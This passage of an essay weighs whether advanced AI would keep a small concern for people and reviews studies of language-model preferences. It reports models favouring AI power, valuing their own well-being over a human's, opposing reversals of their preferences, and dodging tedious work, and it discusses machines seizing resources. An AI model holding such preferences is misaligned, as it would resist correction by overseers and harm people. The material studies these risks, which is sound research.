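An agent can also come to believe that the thing it values doesn't exist. Ngo's later essay *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven. If he becomes convinced that there are no souls and no heaven, he could keep doing whatever would be best if they did exist. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while he is alive.

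An agent might also want to have different values. Someone who hates a neighbor may wish he didn't, and a machine might prefer its values to be simple. If that preference were stronger than the machine's small concern for people, it could justify deleting the concern. But the machine would then be acting on one of its own preferences, so people who expect the deletion have to explain why it would have that preference.

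A footnote in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It* expresses doubt, without giving an argument, that a small preference for giving people what they want would survive once an AI started to reflect and modify itself. This doubt is easiest to defend for an immature AI, whose values may be a jumble of habits with no utility function to protect. Such an AI might also be bad at predicting the effects of its changes. An AI that already understands itself well and has a clear concern for people normally has an incentive to keep that concern.

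*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that agents with changeable values, such as people, won't choose to become maximizers of a single fixed utility function. It calls having such a function "strong coherence". In the discussion below the essay, its author asked a critic whether he would take a pill that turned him into a maximizer of one simple utility function. Another participant said most agents would refuse because, although they would try to resolve conflicts between things they currently care about, becoming maximizers would go against many of their existing preferences.

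A third participant objected that such agents might build maximizers without changing themselves. People are building new kinds of AI without first making themselves any more single-minded. A machine that cared slightly about people could likewise fail to pass this concern on to its successor. That would be a mistake by its own standards, but it could make this mistake if it were in a hurry or didn't understand its own values.

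### Values that bargain with each other

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo proposes treating a mind's goals as if they were separate agents that negotiate over how the mind should change. One of these agents is a wish to make the goals more systematic, while the others try to preserve themselves. Squiggle-maximization then occurs only in the extreme case where that wish has unlimited bargaining power.

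Under this model, a weak goal can last if it secured some influence early on. Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does, and he can usually satisfy them easily because he now has far more resources. He hopes AI systems will treat people in the same way. He admits the model is speculative. It assumes that goals can respond strategically to their situation, which becomes less plausible the smaller and simpler the goal is. It also assumes that later versions of the mind will keep agreements made by earlier, less intelligent versions.

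Another of Ngo's examples shows how merging two goals could let one displace the other. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value each extra cake as much as the last. If they form a single agent whose utility is a weighted sum of theirs, it will give every cake to whoever has more weight. If their weights are equal, it doesn't care how the cakes are divided, so even a tiny bribe could persuade it to give them all to one person. Flipping a coin would be fair, but an expected utility maximizer can't prefer the coin flip to both of its possible results.

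This is another corner solution. When two drives took turns controlling a machine, each might have been partly satisfied, but merging them into a linear sum would leave one completely unsatisfied. So becoming coherent can make an agent behave more single-mindedly, even if it still values both things.

The agent could avoid this by valuing each extra cake for the same person less than the one before. If it maximized √a + √b, where a and b are the numbers of cakes that Alice and Bob receive, it would divide ten cakes equally. This agent would be coherent but would violate Harsanyi's Pareto principle. It would prefer an equal division to a coin flip for all ten cakes, even though Alice and Bob would each be indifferent between the two. Ngo is more inclined to follow Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom so that agents can commit to fairness. Under either approach, a machine that merges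 its drives needn't give everything to the strongest drive.

### Concern for people after long reflection

One reader, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, expected that with enough thought he would stop giving existing beings special consideration. He thought a machine of roughly human ability might share some human concern for weaker creatures, though he considered this unlikely. He expected the machine to lose that concern as it became more intelligent and refined its concepts.

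Habryka compared this with how people stopped caring about gods. Somebody from an earlier age might find it harsh that later generations do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow, but people who no longer believe in gods don't feel they have abandoned any of their values. He thought "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preference" might also turn out to be confused ideas. He wasn't sure what it means for a rat to want something, and thought an AI might find it equally unclear what people want.

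Christiano took Habryka to be saying that intelligent minds would end up impartial between creatures that exist and creatures they could create instead. He thought most people would be skeptical of such a strong claim about where human values lead. Habryka answered that impartiality was only one possibility. He thought the concept of kindness might break down in thousands or even millions of ways, and he expected to disagree even with other humans about the result.

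Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found it implausible that people would choose human extinction after reflection. He might let copies of himself stop existing if the resources had better uses, but partly because he already accepts such a choice. He thought he would probably want to keep alive anyone who preferred not to die, and that most or many humans or aliens would too. He also expected some of them to make binding commitments before they finished reflecting, which would let their present values influence what happened later.

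Another participant suggested that concern for weak creatures could guide how the machine revises its concepts. If the machine noticed that a new definition of "preference" would let it ignore people begging for their lives, its existing concern would give it a reason not to adopt that definition.

The comparison with gods works best for things that turn out not to exist. People exist, so air is a closer comparison. When chemists learned that air was a mixture of gases rather than a basic substance, this left many borderline cases of what counts as air, but it was still clear whether someone at sea level could breathe. Likewise, under most precise definitions of "preference", a person who says she doesn't want to die clearly has one. How likely people are to survive depends on what share of Habryka's thousands of possible endpoints protect such clear cases, not on how many endpoints there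 are.

His argument also gives no reason to expect a machine to have fewer goals. After refining its concepts, a machine could have just as many goals, but care about something other than living people where it was once kind to them. Someone who fears this outcome has to argue that reflection changes what concern for people refers to, which is a different claim from saying that reflection simplifies values.

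### Competition between machines

Selection could remove concern for people among AI systems even if no system chose to give it up. If many AI systems are expanding and those that spend resources on people grow more slowly, the others will end up with a larger share of resources. Christiano considers this pressure trivial for very small amounts of kindness, and a simple model shows why.

Start with two equal groups of machines. One group puts all its resources into growth, while the other spends a constant fraction s of what it would have invested in growth on people. While the first group doubles n times, the second doubles n(1 − s) times, so the second group's size relative to the first falls to

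2^(−ns).

The number of doublings is limited. Growing from one kilogram to 10⁵³ kilograms, roughly the mass of ordinary matter in the observable universe, takes only about 176 doublings.

| Fraction spent on people | Size relative to the other group after 176 doublings |
|---|---|
| One billionth | 99.99999% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.0005% |

Competition would nearly eliminate machines that spent a tenth of their investment on people, but would hardly affect those that spent a billionth. Even in a race where the winner takes everything, spending a billionth on people would lower a machine's chance of winning only from 50% to about 49.9997%, if luck changes each competitor's final size by about 1%. The handicap would matter much more if protecting people exposed the machine to attack, or if the competitors were almost perfectly matched.

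A machine can also avoid the handicap by gaining power first and pursuing its other goals later. A machine that wants to help people in the long run has the same reason to do this as a paperclip maximizer. If both invest everything in growth while the contest lasts, they behave alike, and selection can't favor one over the other. Competition favors machines that seek power effectively, whatever they want the power for. That would make competing machines behave more alike, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of things they value.

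This reply works only for a machine that can plan far ahead and stick to its plan while it waits. One that helps people out of habit, or can't put off helping them, would still fall behind.

Competition might even reward machines that accommodate many values. A commenter on *Coalitional agency* argued that selection favors those who build coalitions, and cited the Persian and Roman empires, which were known for respecting local religions and traditions. The commenter added a condition in a footnote: "if you surrendered!" Such tolerance depends on weaker groups having something to offer or some ability to resist, and people dealing with a superintelligence might have neither.

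Waiting could also let the people the machine cares about die. If it stops spending on them until it has won, and they need its help to survive in the meantime, there may be nobody left to help by the end, even if its concern for them lasts through the whole contest.

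## What do tests of AI models show about coherence and goals?

Researchers can ask today's language models thousands of questions about what they would choose, then check whether each model's answers are consistent and whether models with more consistent answers have fewer goals. They can't yet observe a superintelligence reflecting on its values or competing for a galaxy's resources.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

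For *Utility Engineering*, researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, global poverty falling by 10%, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". Because models don't always repeat their answers, the researchers usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Llama 3.1 405B.

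They then fitted what psychologists call a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a kayak has a mean of 1, ten dollars has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.7, the language model picks the kayak about 84% of the time.

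If these numbers also predict answers that the researchers left out of the fit, the model is choosing much as an agent with a single utility function would. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and preference cycles were rarer, occurring in less than 1% of triples of outcomes in the largest models. A model answering at random would have cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three pairwise choices are cycles.

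The researchers also tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Expected utility theory requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models came closer to meeting this requirement, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

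### What the models valued

A good fit doesn't show how many things a model values, since a coherent agent can value any number of things. But the preferences the researchers found, though disturbing, don't look like a single goal. The models had preferences about 150 US policies, human lives, and the well-being of particular people and AI systems. They tended to assign higher utility to outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and larger models tended to assign lower utility to outcomes that gave it power by force. GPT-4o was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

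To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of having N units of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

An agent whose utility was a sum of such curves would divide its resources among all the goods with a positive weight, as the agent with logarithmic utility did when it gave people a billionth of its resources. But the researchers fitted each good separately and didn't ask the models to divide a budget, so the curves don't show that GPT-4o would divide its resources this way.

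Larger models also resembled one another more in their utilities, which the researchers think may come from overlapping training data. This similarity doesn't mean each model has fewer values, since a hundred people could come to share the same thousand values.

The researchers also changed a model's preferences by training Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When it could answer freely, the model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before this training and 30.0% after. So, at least in this small model, training could replace many preferences while leaving the link between preferences and answers mostly unchanged.

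One kind of inconsistency may grow as models get larger. When larger models chose between $1,000 now and more money later, their answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better than smaller models' answers did. On one such curve, money that is t months away is worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value. An agent using this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. If it still uses the same curve when the year is up, it will switch to the $1,000, and a trader could charge it for the switch. This can happen even if its preferences on each date satisfy the axioms.

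### Answers that change with the format

The main objection to this work is that a model's answers depend heavily on how someone asks. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions.

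They also had the models compare job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values, and rate them on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for reasons before the rating hardly affected the ratings when the letters differed in their attitude to hierarchy (effect size 0.015), but it affected them much more when the letters differed in whether they stressed the long or the short term (0.770).

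Khan and colleagues then retested GPT-4o's preferences among lives from different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favored lives from some of the 11 countries over others, much as it had in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

Both sets of answers could be coherent, because an agent that values lives from all 11 countries equally has no preference cycle. But they describe different preferences, so an experimenter's conclusion about what GPT-4o values will depend on whether the scale has a midpoint.

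*Utility Engineering* also tested robustness by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the wording and option labels, and placing questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed strongly correlated across these changes. These results don't conflict with what Khan and colleagues found, because every version still forced the model to choose.

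*Utility Engineering* averages each model's answers over both orders of a pair of outcomes, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o had no preference among the countries and guessed when forced to choose. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o often picked "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Averaging turns such answers into a tie, as it would with random guesses, but GPT-4o's preferences among countries remained.

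They could still have been a tiebreaker, but the exchange rate suggests something stronger, because a tiebreaker shouldn't outweigh a tenfold difference in the number of lives. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so their result doesn't show whether the ten-to-one rate would hold if a neutral option were offered.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

The choices in these surveys were hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made choices matter slightly more by having each model do the task it picked. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. The models chose between short and long versions of the same job, such as alphabetizing a list. They also chose which questions to answer and which pieces of professional work to do.

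As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. They also continued to respond to many features of the tasks. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature on the choice of questions while holding the others constant, using the Elo scale from chess ratings:

| Feature of the question | Effect on its rating |
|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 |
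| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 |
| The question is obscene | −463 |

A difference of 310 points means a model picks the other question about 86% of the time. These are averages over all the models, so they don't show how many features mattered to the most capable ones. But at least one preference grew stronger with capability, which was to choose the short version of a job more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain this preference.

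Anthropic publishes similar tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the tests in the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover only five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that found only moderate consistency in models' revealed preferences.

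### One ordering or several?

A model could also have several consistent sets of preferences and switch between them. If it ranked Mr. Jones's three properties by cost a third of the time, by space a third and by location a third, its most common choices would form the same cycle as his, and it would make each of those choices two-thirds of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this pattern in seven models that anyone can download, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Given two options at a time, the models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should kill, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and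 the old woman rather than the athlete.

The statistical test is stricter than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the test requires it to pick A over C at least 90% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain in nearly every case, and still did so when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

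This doesn't refute the fit in *Utility Engineering*. The rule assumes every item has the same amount of noise, but the paper's Thurstonian model lets some utilities vary more than others. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. B then beats C almost every time, but A beats C only 58% of the time. That breaks the rule, although all three utilities come from one function and the most common choices form no cycle. The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices is harder to explain this way.

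Chawla and colleagues estimated how many orderings each model needed, giving less weight to orderings the model rarely used. For the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed 1.0, GPT-OSS 20B 3.9 and human respondents 2.6. But Gemma 4 31B needed 3.1 for jokes, so a model can be consistent about one subject and not about another.

A single ordering can reflect several values. For example, one ordering of the people in the car's path can depend on their age, health and occupation. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) describes a test for whether a model ranks seven moral principles in a fixed order. A model that passed would have one ordering and seven values. To pass the weaker version, the model has to side with the higher-ranked principle at least half the time, and to pass the stricter version, at least 90% of the time.

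A model's several orderings may not reflect values at all. A small model, OLMo 3 7B, needed 4.9 orderings to compare the populations of cities, where there is a right answer, so its inconsistency presumably came from patchy knowledge. If the orderings do reflect different values, some of those values could lose influence when the model is made consistent. How much they lost would depend on how developers combined the values, as it did when Alice and Bob merged their wishes for cake.

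### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. They called this consistency "coherence", a sense unrelated to the axioms. A model that keeps failing in the same way might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose failures vary might be what they call a hot mess, with no consistent goal.

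They divided a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. The average squared error is 9 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this calculation suited to probabilities.

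The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain some of this. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, variance also accounted for a larger share of the errors in the longer attempts, which were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

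The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, and the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues called the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent" and said the result about long tasks was their most robust.

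The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. It also points out that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can be high when the error is tiny. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 is almost never far wrong, but its error-incoherence is nearly 1. A rock, which does the same thing every time, scores 0. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

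A machine can easily have low error-incoherence and incoherent preferences, or the reverse. The topping-first machine has a preference cycle, but its error-incoherence would be 0 because it would make the same three trades and ruin the town every time. A machine with perfectly coherent preferences could score close to 1 if it made a different arithmetic mistake on every attempt.

The measure doesn't count values either, because it compares a model's answers with one right answer per task. It is more relevant to whether machines will pursue any goal reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a machine might fail at running its paperclip factory as well as at caring for the town. But the researchers could measure only tasks with a definite target, not open-ended goals such as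 making as many paperclips as possible.

### From answers to the behavior of later machines

A model's stated preferences may not predict its behavior. *Utility Engineering* included open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time, even though both measurements used only words. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that people's stated preferences often differ from their behavior, and that recent work finds the same in language models. Wang and colleagues' design reduces this problem, but a model's preference not to alphabetize 160 words reveals little about how it would act if it controlled a power station.

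These tests would also miss a very small concern for people. Suppose the paperclip machine values a good year for all of humanity as much as eight extra paperclips, and it must choose between a heap of paperclips and the same heap plus the good year. If its utility for each option varies independently with a standard deviation of a million paperclips, it will choose the good year about 50.0002% of the time. Experimenters would have to ask at least tens of billions of times to distinguish this from a coin flip. Yet a concern of that size could still save everyone if the machine's utility function had the right shape.

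Later systems may also be able to change their own goals, which none of the models in these studies did. The closest evidence is from *Utility Engineering*, which asked models about futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. This fits Omohundro's prediction that machines will protect their utility functions, but the paper cautions that it doesn't show current models actively resisting change.

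Ngo predicts that a system's values become simpler as it learns and reflects. Comparing small models with large ones tests this only indirectly, because they are different systems with different training. A more direct test would follow one system as it revised its values and measure how many separate considerations still affected its choices.
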